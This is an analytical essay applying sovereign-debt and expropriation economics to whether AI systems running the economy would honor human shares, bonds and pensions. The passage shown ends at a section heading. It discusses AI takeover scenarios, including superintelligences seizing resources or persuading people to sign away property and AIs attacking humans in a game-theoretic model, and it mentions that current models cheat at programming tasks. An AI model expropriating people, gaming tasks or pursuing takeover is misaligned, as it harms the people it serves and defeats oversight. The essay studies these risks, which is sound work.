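# Would an AI-run economy have reasons to honor human financial claims?

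## What human holders would own, and who could refuse to pay them

In an AI-run economy, AI systems do nearly all productive work and manage the firms, so human labor earns almost nothing. People would live on what they own or are owed, through financial claims such as shares, bonds and pensions. Whether they would keep receiving that money depends on the motives of whoever could refuse to pay it. Economists have studied a closely related problem for decades, because a government that borrows abroad can also refuse to pay, and no court can force it to.

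Suppose a retired person in an AI-run economy receives $12,000 a year in distributions from an index fund, $4,000 in interest on a government bond and $24,000 from a state pension. All three payments go into the same bank account, but the promises behind them differ a good deal.

The fund promises the retiree least, because she gets a share of whatever the firms in the index choose to distribute. Ownership protects her because shareholders can vote out a board that hoards profits and sue managers who loot the company. Her broker, the fund and a securities depository keep the records, and courts and regulators enforce them. The bond is a stricter promise, under which a treasury owes a fixed sum on a fixed date and is in default if it misses that date. A register lists the holder, and her remedy is to sue the state in its own courts. The pension is a promise in a statute. An agency keeps the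 contribution record, the government pays largely out of current taxes, and a legislature can rewrite the formula, with voters as the main check.

Each of these rights is ultimately an entry in somebody's database, which moves money only while someone with power acts on it. *On Owning Galaxies* (Simon Lermen, 2026) makes this point about property in general and adds that people already routinely ignore such entries. The three claims would also insure one another less well than they do now. When wages bring in little tax, the treasury would have to fund both the bond and the pension by taxing AI-run firms, and the index fund would get its returns from the same firms.

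### Why wages would not fill the gap

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough compute (computing power), and the stock of compute keeps growing. The cost of the compute that could do a job then limits what the job pays. If the compute needed for the most demanding part of an accountant's work rents for $60 a day, no employer will pay the accountant more than $60 a day. The wage stays above zero because compute has other uses, so an accountant who frees up $60 worth of it is worth hiring for anything less. Some jobs may stay with humans permanently, but only those that pay too little to be worth automating.

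Labor's share of output is the compute it would take to replace all workers, divided by the sum of that compute and the machines' compute. The share goes to zero because machine compute can grow without limit while the compute needed to replace workers is bounded. Restrepo values a person at up to 10^18 operations per second, or 8 × 10^27 for eight billion people. If machines had 10^30, labor could earn at most 0.8 percent of output. He puts machines' present capacity at 10^21 and their long-run limit at perhaps 10^54. By this measure machines have a long way to grow, but it probably overstates labor's share, since better algorithms lower the compute needed to replace a worker.

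Labor's share of income can shrink toward zero without wages falling. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work there as before. That argument fails if people and machines compete for another scarce resource, such as land or energy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), expected wages to fall to the cost of keeping a machine running, but thought humans would still live well because they own land, capital and robots. In both accounts, how well a person does relative to the rest of the economy comes to depend on what they own. Restrepo's finding that most income goes to the owners of compute takes for granted that markets pay every owner in full and that somebody upholds their title.

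### The position of a lender to a state

Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, treat weak enforcement as the defining feature of lending to states. Unlike a sovereign, a private borrower always answers to some legal authority, at least technically. In their model, a government can refuse to pay its foreign debts and can also expropriate foreign-owned capital, meaning take it without adequate compensation, so shareholders are exposed along with bondholders.

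Our retiree's claims are domestic, and today her country's courts back them. But suppose AIs run the registers, draft the judgments and carry them out. Enforcing a ruling against the deciding party, meaning whoever can in practice pay human holders or refuse to, would then require that party's cooperation. Her claims would still legally be domestic, but she would have the same problem as someone who lends to a state and has to rely on it to comply with rulings against it.

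Sovereigns can usually pay their debts. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, observe that a country's debt is almost always less than the assets of its government and citizens. They conclude that insolvency is not really the issue and that repayment is "largely voluntary". Human claims would be even easier to afford in a fast-growing AI-run economy, so willingness to pay would matter even more.

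Voluntary payment is common. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, count 248 defaults on foreign debt by 107 states and other sovereign entities since 1820. The chance that a borrower defaults on its commercial creditors is about 1.7 percent a year, and the estimates they review put creditors' average losses at 37 to 40 percent. Governments have also taken foreign-owned firms. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite a count of at least 1,535 foreign firms that governments in 76 developing countries forced out of their investments between 1960 and 1976. Those firms held about 4 percent of the foreign-owned stock in the countries concerned. This is a better record than one might expect from borrowers whom nobody can force to pay. But most of these states still wanted something from foreigners, and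 an AI-run economy might not want anything from human holders.

Bolton et al. (2023) argue in *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* that, even for states, models based on willingness to pay fit poorly with several facts about how sovereign debt trades and how governments service it. They open with Kenneth Rogoff's verdict that the most popular of these models have "limited practical relevance". That is a good reason not to use the models for numerical forecasts about AIs, but they remain useful as a list of what a debtor could lose by refusing to pay.

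### When paying is the cheaper choice

In Eaton and colleagues' simplest model, a country borrows an amount L, owes (1 + i)L a period later, and suffers a penalty P if it does not pay. It pays when P is at least (1 + i)L. If interest is 10 percent and the penalty is worth 110, lenders will lend at most 100. Without a penalty, they will lend nothing. Nobody in the model defaults, because lenders foresee when a borrower would refuse to pay.

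Human holders would lack that safeguard. A bank can limit a loan to an amount the borrower would rather repay than face the penalty for default. But people would have bought their shares and earned their pensions while courts still worked, and nobody would have limited those claims to what a payer would hand over voluntarily. The penalty for refusing to pay would therefore have to be large enough to make honoring the existing claims the better choice.

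With many periods the comparison is between streams of costs and payments. Thomas and Worrall call a contract self-enforcing when the long-term benefits of keeping to it exceed any short-term gain from breaking it. For human holders the condition is this: the deciding party pays if the present value of the costs of refusing is at least the present value of the payments it would avoid. (The present value of a stream is the single sum today that is worth as much as the whole stream.)

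Suppose human holders as a group receive 100 a year forever, and the party deciding whether to pay them discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The payments are worth 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 today. If refusing to pay caused that party a one-off loss of 1,500, the loss would be too small to protect the holders, but a loss of 100 every year would be just enough.

If the payments instead grow by 3 percent a year, as dividends might in a growing economy, their present value rises to 100 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 5,000. If refusing costs a flat 150 a year, which has a present value of 3,000, the condition fails, even though in the first year a refusal would cost more than it saved. A deciding party that could choose when to stop would keep paying for about fourteen years, until the annual payment passed 150, and then refuse. A long record of punctual payments would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems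 that the payments will continue.

A known end date is worse. Thomas and Worrall point out that the host country would certainly expropriate in a final period, because it would have no future business to protect, and that an investor who foresaw this would never invest. A date after which humans have nothing left that the deciding party wants would have much the same effect.

Bonds and shares need not fail together. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, write a separate condition for each. A government gets some benefit P from honoring its contracts, and U measures how much it values the resources it keeps. It defaults on a bond payment b when

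U(output) > U(output − b) + P,

and it expropriates investors who hold a fraction φ of the output when

U(output) > U((1 − φ) × output) + P.

P can differ between the two cases, but suppose it is 50 in both, φ is 10 percent, and the government values every extra unit of output equally. At an output of 400, the investors' share is 40 and the government does not seize it. At 600, the share is 60 and the government does. A bond that pays 40 is safe at both levels. A government that values extra output much more in bad years than in good ones is most tempted to seize shares in bad years, when it is also tempted to default. Tomz and Wright call the two motives for seizing shares "opportunism" and "desperation", and they find that defaults and expropriations came in alternating waves across much of the twentieth century.

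Nobody knows which kind of government a given AI would resemble. One that could always use more resources would be closer to the opportunist, so growth alone would put the index fund at risk unless the AI also stood to lose more by refusing to pay. The bond would be safer, though its fixed $4,000 would buy a shrinking share of the economy.

Economists have proposed several ways that refusing to pay could hurt the party that refuses. It could lose future borrowing, trade and collateral, and face other direct sanctions from creditors. The refusal could also do financial damage to its own banks and firms. Finally, it could suffer a wider loss of reputation, which includes the precedent effect, the fear among other owners that they may be next.

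### Who would be deciding

How many of these costs apply depends on who decides whether to pay. If a single AI controls production, the registers and the use of force, it has no lenders to court or fellow owners to reassure, so it would gain nothing from a reputation for repayment. Its only reasons to pay would be whatever humans could physically withhold or destroy, and whatever it happens to value for its own sake. Lermen's historical comparison is the Aztecs, who were rich in gold and militarily weaker than the Spanish who took it.

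Several AIs that deal with one another would need some rule about who owns what. Lermen agrees but argues that the rule wouldn't protect humans, because they would not be parties to the agreement. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, expects the AIs to respect everyone's property for fear of losing their own next. In a coalition, then, an AI that broke the rule could lose the others' trust, but Lermen and Assadi disagree about whether it would also lose their trust by refusing to pay humans.

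The party deciding whether to pay could also be a state, or a small group of people who rely on AIs. Such people have human motives. They probably own shares and have relatives on pensions, and some may face elections. But they would no longer need anyone else's work, which removes one old reason for restraint. Lermen asks whether a chief executive who had aligned a powerful AI to himself would step down because the board had the legal right to remove him, and plainly thinks he would not.

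The answer may differ from claim to claim. A treasury can stop paying a bond on its own authority, and a legislature can quickly cut a pension. Someone could cancel an index fund only by controlling the depositories, the courts or a great many firms at once. Shares may therefore be the hardest of the three to refuse while power stays divided, but they lose that advantage if one party holds all the power.

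### Whether the question arises at all

The comparison of humans to retirees goes back at least to the economist Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which likened living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Someone with no skills to sell needs to care much less about the natives' values than about whether they respect property. Hanson hoped that robots would use the same law with humans as they used to keep the peace among themselves. Human "retirement income" should then buy a comfortable place in a very rich world. One reader replied that such law would have to prevent the concentration of power, and that this might work with many competing AIs but not with one.

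A longer reply, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, starts with the idea that, at first glance, the powerful would take a person's property whenever its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the person might produce with it. Once the person produces next to nothing, only the cost of stealing protects their property, which restates the self-enforcement condition.

Others doubt that human shareholdings would survive at all. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander had set out an argument that the distribution of wealth would freeze. AI does all the work and everyone gets equally good investment advice, so every fortune grows at the same rate and the rich stay rich. (This leaves out dilution, the shrinking of an owner's share without anyone taking anything.) Lermen finds the argument wildly unimaginative, and thinks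 old shareholdings would become worthless whether or not the AI cared about humanity. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have to choose between keeping the universe and handing it to people who might later replace the AI, and he expects it to keep the universe. Even if it nominally respected property, it could talk people into signing theirs away. And an AI that had humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *Dos Capital* quotes, similarly scorns the "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption" that property rights assigned by humans survive.

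Alexander, replying beneath Lermen's essay, concedes the first branch, that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. He disputes the second, arguing that developers are not trying to build an AI that pursues the moral good and redistributes all wealth. They train models to follow a specification, a document whose instructions are roughly to serve users, obey the law and defer to some corporate board. If that method still works as AIs become superintelligent, he argues, the new order would grow out of the old one and money could stay valuable, because the people in charge are rich and like the existing order, and nobody would have time to replace it during such a transition. He defends this as one of many possible scenarios.

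One commenter questioned the "if", noting that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they have not absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that no known method generalizes fully yet, but that if humans survive, it will be because one eventually did, and it could be this one. Lermen objected that developers write these documents for chatbots, and that OpenAI's tells its models not to act as enforcers of the law, an odd foundation for AIs that are supposed to uphold property. This objection has less force against AIs that owe money than against AIs that enforce payment, because a model can pay what it owes without policing anyone else. The retiree does still need somebody to enforce payment.

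Lermen's first branch also assumes, without showing in detail, that an AI would lose little by taking everything. An AI that wants the universe for itself would still have reason to pay as long as it would lose more by refusing, so the size of that loss matters even on his premises. Alexander's scenario does not settle the question either. If AIs do follow their specifications, whoever can amend the specification decides whether the retiree gets paid, and she needs those people to have reasons to keep paying her.

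## Future borrowing: would AIs need human savings again?

*Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) argues that states repay largely because a borrower that refuses to pay may never get another loan. In the paper's model, the borrower's income rises and falls, but it would rather spend a steady amount, so it values being able to borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. If it refuses to pay, lenders turn it away for good. A government with a good harvest therefore repays last year's loan because it expects to need another in a future famine.

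Suppose a borrower's income alternates between 60 in bad years and 101 in good years, and the interest rate is 5 percent. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in each good year, so it can spend 80 every year. If it refuses to repay, it can spend 101 in good years but only 60 in bad ones. Whether it gains by refusing depends on how much it dislikes swings in spending. If a 1 percent change in spending matters equally to it at every level (logarithmic utility), the drop from 80 to 60 hurts more than the rise from 80 to 101 helps, and it will repay unless it discounts the future at more than about 23 percent a year. If every extra unit is worth the same to it, it will refuse, because keeping 21 now is worth more to it than being able to borrow 20 next year.

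Here the penalty for default is the loss of future loans, and the size of that penalty limits how much lenders will lend. Eaton and colleagues add that the threat of exclusion is stronger against a borrower whose income varies more, and weaker against one that can even out its spending in other ways, as a country exposed to crop failure might by building irrigation dams. Charging defaulters a higher interest rate cannot replace cutting them off, because a borrower that does not intend to repay has no reason to care about the rate.

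An AI-run economy could also have bad years, for example if a solar storm wrecked the power grid or a new generation of chips failed. It is less clear that the deciding party would mind. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would not give up any resources to even out good and bad years. People in control of very productive AIs might mind more, but a bad year would still leave them rich. Even ordinary countries seem to gain little from steadier spending. Bolton et al. report that in quantitative models the gain is so small that fear of being shut out of future borrowing alone supports almost no debt. An AI-run economy would probably also grow fast, and Eaton and Gersovitz warn that fast-growing countries may have less incentive to repay, because they do not expect to borrow again once net repayments fall due.

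### How long lenders stay away

Modern lenders often return soon after a government defaults, although some models assume permanent exclusion. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, traced 54,881 loans and bonds that public borrowers in 120 emerging and developing countries took from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. About two-thirds of defaulting governments got new credit from at least one such creditor within a year, well before reaching a settlement on the old debt. The median wait was nine months.

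Earlier estimates of how long countries are excluded from capital markets after a default ran from three to seven years. Much of the gap comes from the data, because repayments to some creditors can hide new loans from others in national totals. The definition of access also matters. In *Duration of Capital Market Exclusion*, Dias, Richmond and Westfahl (2024) measure from the date a country settles with its creditors, and find that it can regain access at once or only after several years, depending on the test. A country that borrows $5 billion and repays $5 billion in the same year has access if the test is new loans, but not if it is net inflows. On a strict version of the net measure that Tomz and Wright report, half of defaulters had not regained access seven years after their default ended.

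Lenders have been stricter in the past. Tomz and Wright cite a study of 16 states that defaulted between 1820 and 1870. Of these, only Greece borrowed while in default, and it needed guarantees from England, France and Russia.

Default still sharply reduces a government's access to credit. Graf von Luckner and Horn estimate that new credit falls by 53 percent on average and by around 90 percent in the fourth year, and that a full recovery takes more than a decade. More than half of a government's private foreign creditors never lend to it again, and much of the new money comes from lenders who specialize in distressed countries. So a defaulting state can still borrow, but it suffers mostly from having fewer creditors. If an AI refused to pay humans, the comparable loss would depend on how much of its credit came from humans and whether its other lenders left too.

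### Saving instead of borrowing

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff proved that even if lenders stayed away forever, that would not be enough to make a borrower repay, provided it can save. The theorem is usually dated to its publication in 1989, but the proof is already in their working paper *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1988).

The borrower in the example can refuse to repay the 21 in a good year and put 19.05 of it into savings at 5 percent. By the next bad year the savings have grown to 20, the amount lenders used to provide. In each later good year it owes nothing and sets aside another 19.05.

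| | Spending in bad years | Spending in good years |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing or saving | 60 | 101 |
| Borrows 20, repays 21 | 80 | 80 |
| Refuses once, then saves 19.05 | 80 | 81.95 |

It gains 1.95 in every good year, including the first, and loses nothing in bad years. The present value of those gains is 21, which equals the debt it refused to pay. Its preference for steady spending no longer gives it a reason to repay the lenders, because it can now keep its spending steady without them.

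The general theorem also covers uncertain income. Bulow and Rogoff assume that the borrower is too small to affect the world interest rate r and prefers more to less, and that lenders compete and care only about expected returns. They also assume that creditors cannot seize the borrower's assets or interfere with its trade. After a default, the borrower can never again borrow on its reputation for repayment, but it can buy contracts that it pays for in advance, such as a deposit or an insurance policy. The present value of all its future income must also be finite, which for steadily growing income means that r exceeds the growth rate.

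The proof involves finding the worst moment for lenders. Let D be the expected present value of all the borrower's remaining payments to lenders, minus their further loans to the borrower. Let W be the present value of all the borrower's income from this year on.

1. D can never exceed W, so there is a smallest fraction k for which D never exceeds kW, whatever happens.
2. Because k is the smallest such fraction, at some point D must reach kW or come very close to it. The borrower stops paying then.
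3. It buys a one-year contract that will pay kW − D next year, with D worked out as if it had never defaulted, and it buys a new one every year after that. The payoff is never negative, so the seller never has to trust the borrower.
4. If this year's income is y and the payment lenders expected is P, a fair price for the contract is k(W − y) − (D − P). The borrower also collects kW − D from last year's contract, so its net outlay is P − ky.

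The old lenders wanted P, so the borrower gains ky every year. (In the first year it has no earlier contract to collect on, but because D equals kW, the new one costs only P − ky.) Lenders who foresee this will not lend, so k must be zero. In the example, W is 1,701 in a good year and D is 21, so k is 1/81. The borrower could spend an extra 1/81 of its income each year, 1.25 in good years and 0.74 in bad ones, which is again worth 21 today.

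A defaulter's savings do not have to be very good, which matters because it may have nowhere safe to keep them. Eaton and Gersovitz expected creditors to confiscate assets held abroad, which could leave a government with gold that earns no interest. Bulow and Rogoff agree, and think confiscation is the real reason defaulters have trouble in capital markets. With gold, the borrower in the example would set aside 20 instead of 19.05 and still come out 1 ahead in each good year. It would be better off defaulting even if its savings lost 4 percent a year.

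In an AI-run economy, the deciding party could save by stockpiling fuel and spare parts, building more power plants than it needs in a normal year, or holding claims on other AIs. Chips would be a poor store of value if better ones kept arriving. Claims on other AIs would be safe only if those AIs kept their promises, so a coalition whose members distrusted one another might have to rely on physical stocks. Human creditors could seize the savings only if courts and enforcers still acted against the deciding party.

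Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem covers creditors who can impose a direct sanction, such as blocking trade. The borrower will then repay debts up to the present value of the sanctions, and a good repayment record does not raise that limit. Bulow and Rogoff cite historical research in which a country's access to credit tracked its trade and the size of its economy, not its past repayments. However, most of the studies in Tomz and Wright's survey find that past defaulters pay higher interest. That could be because lenders remember the defaults, or because the same countries remain risky for other reasons.

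### Debt that never has to shrink

The theorem has an important exception because it assumes that future income has a finite present value. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, drop that assumption and let the interest rate adjust. The only punishment for default is still the loss of future borrowing, and a defaulter can still save. In their simplest case, debt is self-enforcing when the interest rate is no higher than the economy's growth rate.

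Suppose a borrower owes 100 in an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, and lenders let the debt grow at the same pace. Next year it can borrow 103. At an interest rate of 2 percent, it will owe 102, so it can repay the old lenders from the new loan and keep 1. Defaulting would end this yearly gain. At 5 percent, it will owe 105 and have to find the other 2 from its own income, so Bulow and Rogoff's argument applies again.

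Such low rates can arise by themselves. If nobody can commit to repay, everyone faces a borrowing limit, so savers compete for a small supply of claims and accept a low return. The low return also makes saving after a default less attractive. But the debt is a bubble in the economist's sense, since its value depends on the expectation that later lenders will keep buying it. An earlier draft, *Bubbles and Private Liquidity* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2003), describes how credit can collapse simply because people start to expect it to.

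The exception also fails if default causes any loss of output. Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis (2014), in *Self-Enforcing Debt, Reputation, and the Role of Interest Rates*, add such a loss to the same model. However small the loss, interest rates must then exceed growth rates in equilibrium, and a borrower can owe at most the present value of the output it would lose. That limit can still be high when the two rates are close. If default reduces income by 0.1 percent every year and the interest rate is 0.1 percentage points above growth, the lost output is worth a full year's income. With a gap of 5 points, it is worth only 2 percent of a year's income.

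How large would the gap be in an AI-run economy? The answer below is an original calculation, not a published result. If labor earns nothing, all income comes from capital. Let r now be the average return on wealth after depreciation, counting capital gains, and let s be the share of that income which its owners save. Wealth K then yields rK a year and grows by s × r × K, so the growth rate is

g = s × r.

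Today people save out of their wages as well as their returns, which lets wealth grow faster than its own return. An AI-run economy would lack saving from wages, so it would grow as fast as the average return only if owners saved everything. With a return of 10 percent and a saving rate of 70 percent, it would grow by 7 percent. A borrower that owed 100 at the average return would have to pay 110 the next year. It could borrow 107 if its debt grew with the economy, and would have to cover the other 3 itself. As long as wealth and output grew at the same pace, better algorithms would raise the return along with growth, so they would not close the gap.

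An AI that wants to expand might save nearly all its income. With a saving rate of 99 percent and a return of 10 percent, growth would be only 0.1 percentage points below the return, and even a trivial cost of default could support a large debt. But people who live on their claims spend money on things like food and rent instead of saving it, which helps keep growth below the average return.

But the average return is not the right rate for every debt, because safe or easily traded claims can pay less, sometimes less than the growth rate. In the example with 7 percent growth, a safe bond might pay 4 percent, so an issuer that had borrowed 100 would owe 104 and could borrow 107. Hellwig and Lorenzoni suggest that banks and other issuers of such claims could have reason to repay even without collateral. When the future is uncertain, a safe rate below average growth is not enough to establish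 this, because the exact condition depends on market prices for income in both good and bad times. This is still the best argument that our retiree's government bond would be honored. It doesn't extend to her index fund, because shares earn the average return, or to her state pension, which isn't traded.

Savers must first regard the bond as safe, and in an AI-run economy they might prefer the debts of other AIs. Even at a low interest rate, a debt can roll over forever only if its lenders, taken together, put in at least as much new money as they take out. To do her part, the retiree would have to spend her $4,000 of yearly interest on new bonds, but she needs it for groceries. A population without wages has little to lend except what the AI-run economy has just paid it. AIs with savings could buy the new bonds instead. Keeping those buyers would give the issuer a reason to pay, but it might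 find a way to pay them and not the retiree.

### What human savings could still buy

Human savings would matter most during the transition, while AI-run firms are still building power plants and data centers faster than they can pay for them out of earnings. That need ends once earnings catch up with investment. Suppose an AI-run sector earns 100 this year and wants to invest 300, and that its earnings grow by 50 percent a year and its planned investment by 20 percent. It needs outside money for five years, about 914 in total. From the sixth year its earnings cover all its investment, so it still owes its investors but no longer needs new money from them.

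Eaton and colleagues show why the threat of exclusion fails in such a case. The threat works only if money may flow in both directions in the future. A country that borrows to build up its capital eventually gains nothing from more foreign capital, and from then on money flows only to its creditors. It loses nothing by being shut out, so it stops paying. Human investors may still put money into AI firms because courts protect them for now. Punctual interest and dividends during the five years of fundraising would again be weak evidence of what comes later, since the new money exceeds the payments. Uncertainty about when the need for funds would end wouldn't help much, because the sector would keep paying only until then.

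Some owners can impose a longer-lasting penalty by excluding people who default. Eaton and colleagues mention a model in which landlords collect rent because a tenant who absconds has to leave the land behind and cannot get any more. Savers would be in that position only if their money bought something that AIs kept needing and could not make for themselves.

The need for insurance might last longer, because shocks never stop. Even a rich AI might want outside money after losing its data centers in a storm. But human holders would make poor insurers of an AI-run economy, because their wealth consists of claims on that same economy. If a solar storm halved the earnings of every AI-run firm, index funds and tax-financed pensions would fall too, and people would have least to lend when AIs most wanted it. Humans could insure against a misfortune that struck only one AI, but so could the other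 AIs, which would own more and might judge the risk better. Humans would have an advantage only with assets that held their value when AI-run firms failed, such as farmland or stores of food, and these would probably be small next to the losses.

Once AIs own most of the wealth, they can lend to one another. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that when borrowers do better with their existing lenders than with new ones, reputation can support debt only up to the cost of switching. For AIs that cost could be very low. Suppose the deciding party borrows 1,000, and replacing the human part of the money raises its interest rate on the whole amount from 5 to 5.2 percent, which adds 2 a year. If it owes human holders 100 a year, as in the earlier example, refusing to pay them saves it fifty times the added interest.

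An AI borrower would have more reason to keep paying humans if defaulting on them also led AI lenders to refuse it credit. Eaton and colleagues note that exclusion requires potential lenders, not only the injured ones, to find it in their own interest to refuse. AIs with money to lend would have little reason to refuse a borrower merely because it had stopped paying humans, unless they took this as a sign that it might later default on them too.

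## Trade: what humans could withhold

A borrower that can save loses little when lenders turn it away, but it may lose much more if it cannot trade. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argue that the threat of losing trade is the main reason states repay. The debtor in their model is a small country whose goods are worth more abroad than at home. If it defaults, its creditors go to court in the countries it trades with, try to seize its shipments and cut off its short-term trade credit. The country can then consume the goods itself, or ship them by roundabout routes and lose part of their value.

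The two sides bargain over what the country must pay to trade in peace. They take turns making offers, and both know that the country can reopen any deal later. Each year the creditors end up with a share q of what the exports fetch on the world market:

q = min[ (γ + δ) / (2γ + δ + r), (P − 1) / P, β ]

Creditors get the smallest of three shares of export value. The first, (γ + δ) / (2γ + δ + r), is what they could get if only impatience mattered, where δ is the rate at which the country discounts the future, r is the creditors' interest rate, and γ is the rate at which the goods spoil while the two sides argue. The second, (P − 1) / P, is the gain from trade, where P is the price abroad of goods worth 1 at home. The third, β, is the share that creditors can make the country lose by obstructing its trade. The last two are upper limits because the country would keep its goods at home rather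 than give up more than the whole gain from trade, and would accept the obstruction rather than pay more than it would lose from it.

Suppose the country's exports fetch 100 a year abroad and would be worth 80 at home, and its creditors could cost it 10 a year by interfering with the trade. The country discounts the future at 10 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent and the goods don't spoil. If the split depended only on how impatient each side was, the creditors would get 67 a year. But the whole gain from trade is 20, and the creditors can take away only 10 of it, so they get 10. At 5 percent interest, 10 a year forever is worth 200, so a lender who understood this would lend no more than 200, whatever the country promised.

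Claims above that limit are worth nothing. In July 1987, bids for bank loans to troubled governments ranged from 11 cents on the dollar for Peru to 97 cents for Turkey. Bulow and Rogoff argue that forgiving 10 or 20 percent of a heavily indebted country's debt would barely help it, since it would probably never have paid that part.

In an AI-run economy, the deciding party would be the debtor, and "trade" means everything it gains from human cooperation. Suppose human claims pay 5 percent of yearly output, and the deciding party would lose 0.5 percent of output without any human cooperation. Trade then gives it reason to pay at most 0.5 percent, a tenth of what people are owed. If it cut every claim equally, our retiree's $40,000 a year would become $4,000. If the two sides split the gain from cooperation evenly, she would get $2,000. She might get even less, because the more patient side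 bargains better, and an AI can probably wait longer than someone who has to buy groceries. Doubling everyone's claims on paper would not raise the total paid.

The 0.5 percent also has to be the deciding party's net loss, after subtracting what it pays for human help. If people's land and work add 0.5 percent to output but the deciding party pays 0.3 percent of output in rent and wages, it would lose only 0.2 percent from a boycott.

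A boycott would be hard to organize, too. Banks that lend to a government write clauses into their contracts that let them bargain as a group. A farmer who leases land to an AI-run firm but owns no shares would lose rent by joining a boycott and gain nothing when dividends resumed. But in the model, obstruction hurts both sides, so they always settle before it happens, and the retiree can expect a series of cuts instead of a sudden stop.

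### What default has done to trade

Rose (2002), in *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts*, estimated how much trade countries lose after a default. He used data on trade between more than 200 countries and territories from 1948 to 1997, and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two places from their size, wealth and distance. He also controlled for factors such as a shared language, trade agreements and International Monetary Fund lending. He dated defaults by when debtors renegotiated with creditor governments through an informal group called the Paris Club. After a deal, trade between the debtor and those creditors was about 8 percent lower for around fifteen years, a total loss of roughly one year's trade.

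Creditors might have caused the fall in trade on purpose, or it might have come from a shortage of trade credit. Rose knew of no creditor country that had ever used formal legal sanctions over a default. But he found that the debtor's trade with other countries recovered sooner than its trade with creditors, which he took as a hint that creditors were punishing it.

Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is it punishment?*, tested that idea directly. If sanctions cause the decline, a defaulter's trade with its creditors should fall more than its trade with other countries. They found that it does not, and saw little sign that the major creditors punish as a group. In a later survey, *The Costs of Sovereign Default*, Sandleris (2016) puts the fall in a defaulter's total trade at about 3.2 percent a year over the first five years, and thinks sanctions are an unlikely cause. Mitchener and Weidenmier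 (2004), in *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?*, found that from 1870 to 1914 trade dropped significantly only where creditor countries used gunboat diplomacy.

These results are weaker evidence against the trade explanation than they might seem, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and the Paris Club deals in Rose's data are themselves settlements. But they leave the theory dependent on what debtors feared. Peruvian officials estimated that evading sanctions after a total default would cost 10 to 15 percent of the value of the country's trade. Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, explained why his government had not refused to pay by pointing out that Mexico imported 30 percent of its food. It is hard to think of anything an AI-run economy would need from people as badly as Mexico needed food.

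Punishment also has to do whoever imposes it more good than harm. In one of Rose's examples, a creditor facing a defaulter gets 0 if it keeps trading and −2 if it restricts trade. Restricting trade makes sense only if it deters other debtors or stops the same debtor from defaulting again. People facing a single AI would have no other debtors to deter.

### Trade as an alternative to conflict

Trade might also protect people by giving AIs a reason not to attack them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make this case for AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law a company may shut down or retrain such an AI whenever it likes, so the AI has reason to strike first, and people have reason to strike before it does. Their illustrative payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does,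 although both would be better off if neither attacked:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A treaty against attacking would not help, because no court would survive an attack to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that the two sides can strike small bargains that courts can enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have had by attacking. Peace is then stable if each side expects the other to keep it, though mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein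 think granting the rights early would help create that expectation.

The count of 1,667 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more bargains are needed, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. If each side discounts by 0.05 percent from one bargain to the next, about 3,600 bargains are needed. At 0.06 percent or more, no number is enough, because 3 / 0.0006 = 5,000. With one bargain a day, that 0.06 percent limit comes to about 24 percent a year, so trade would be clearly better than attacking at ordinary interest rates. With one bargain a month, the limit is only 0.7 percent a year, and attacking would usually be the better choice.

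So the size of annual trade matters relative to what an attacker could take. In the earlier example, human cooperation is worth 0.5 percent of output a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, its present value is a tenth of one year's output, while human claims that pay 5 percent of output a year are worth a whole year's output.

The costs of war could give AIs some further reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would accept any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if AIs would win 99 times in 100 and the war destroyed only 1 percent of resources, they could expect 98 percent from fighting, and people could bargain for no more than 2 percent. The argument applies to AIs that face a real risk of losing, and Salib and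 Goldstein grant that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

Even a lasting peace would not guarantee the retiree's income. An AI could keep buying from people and honoring those contracts while refusing to pay their pensions. People would have to refuse new trade unless the AI paid the old claims, and the value of that trade would again limit what they could get.

### What an hour of human work would be worth

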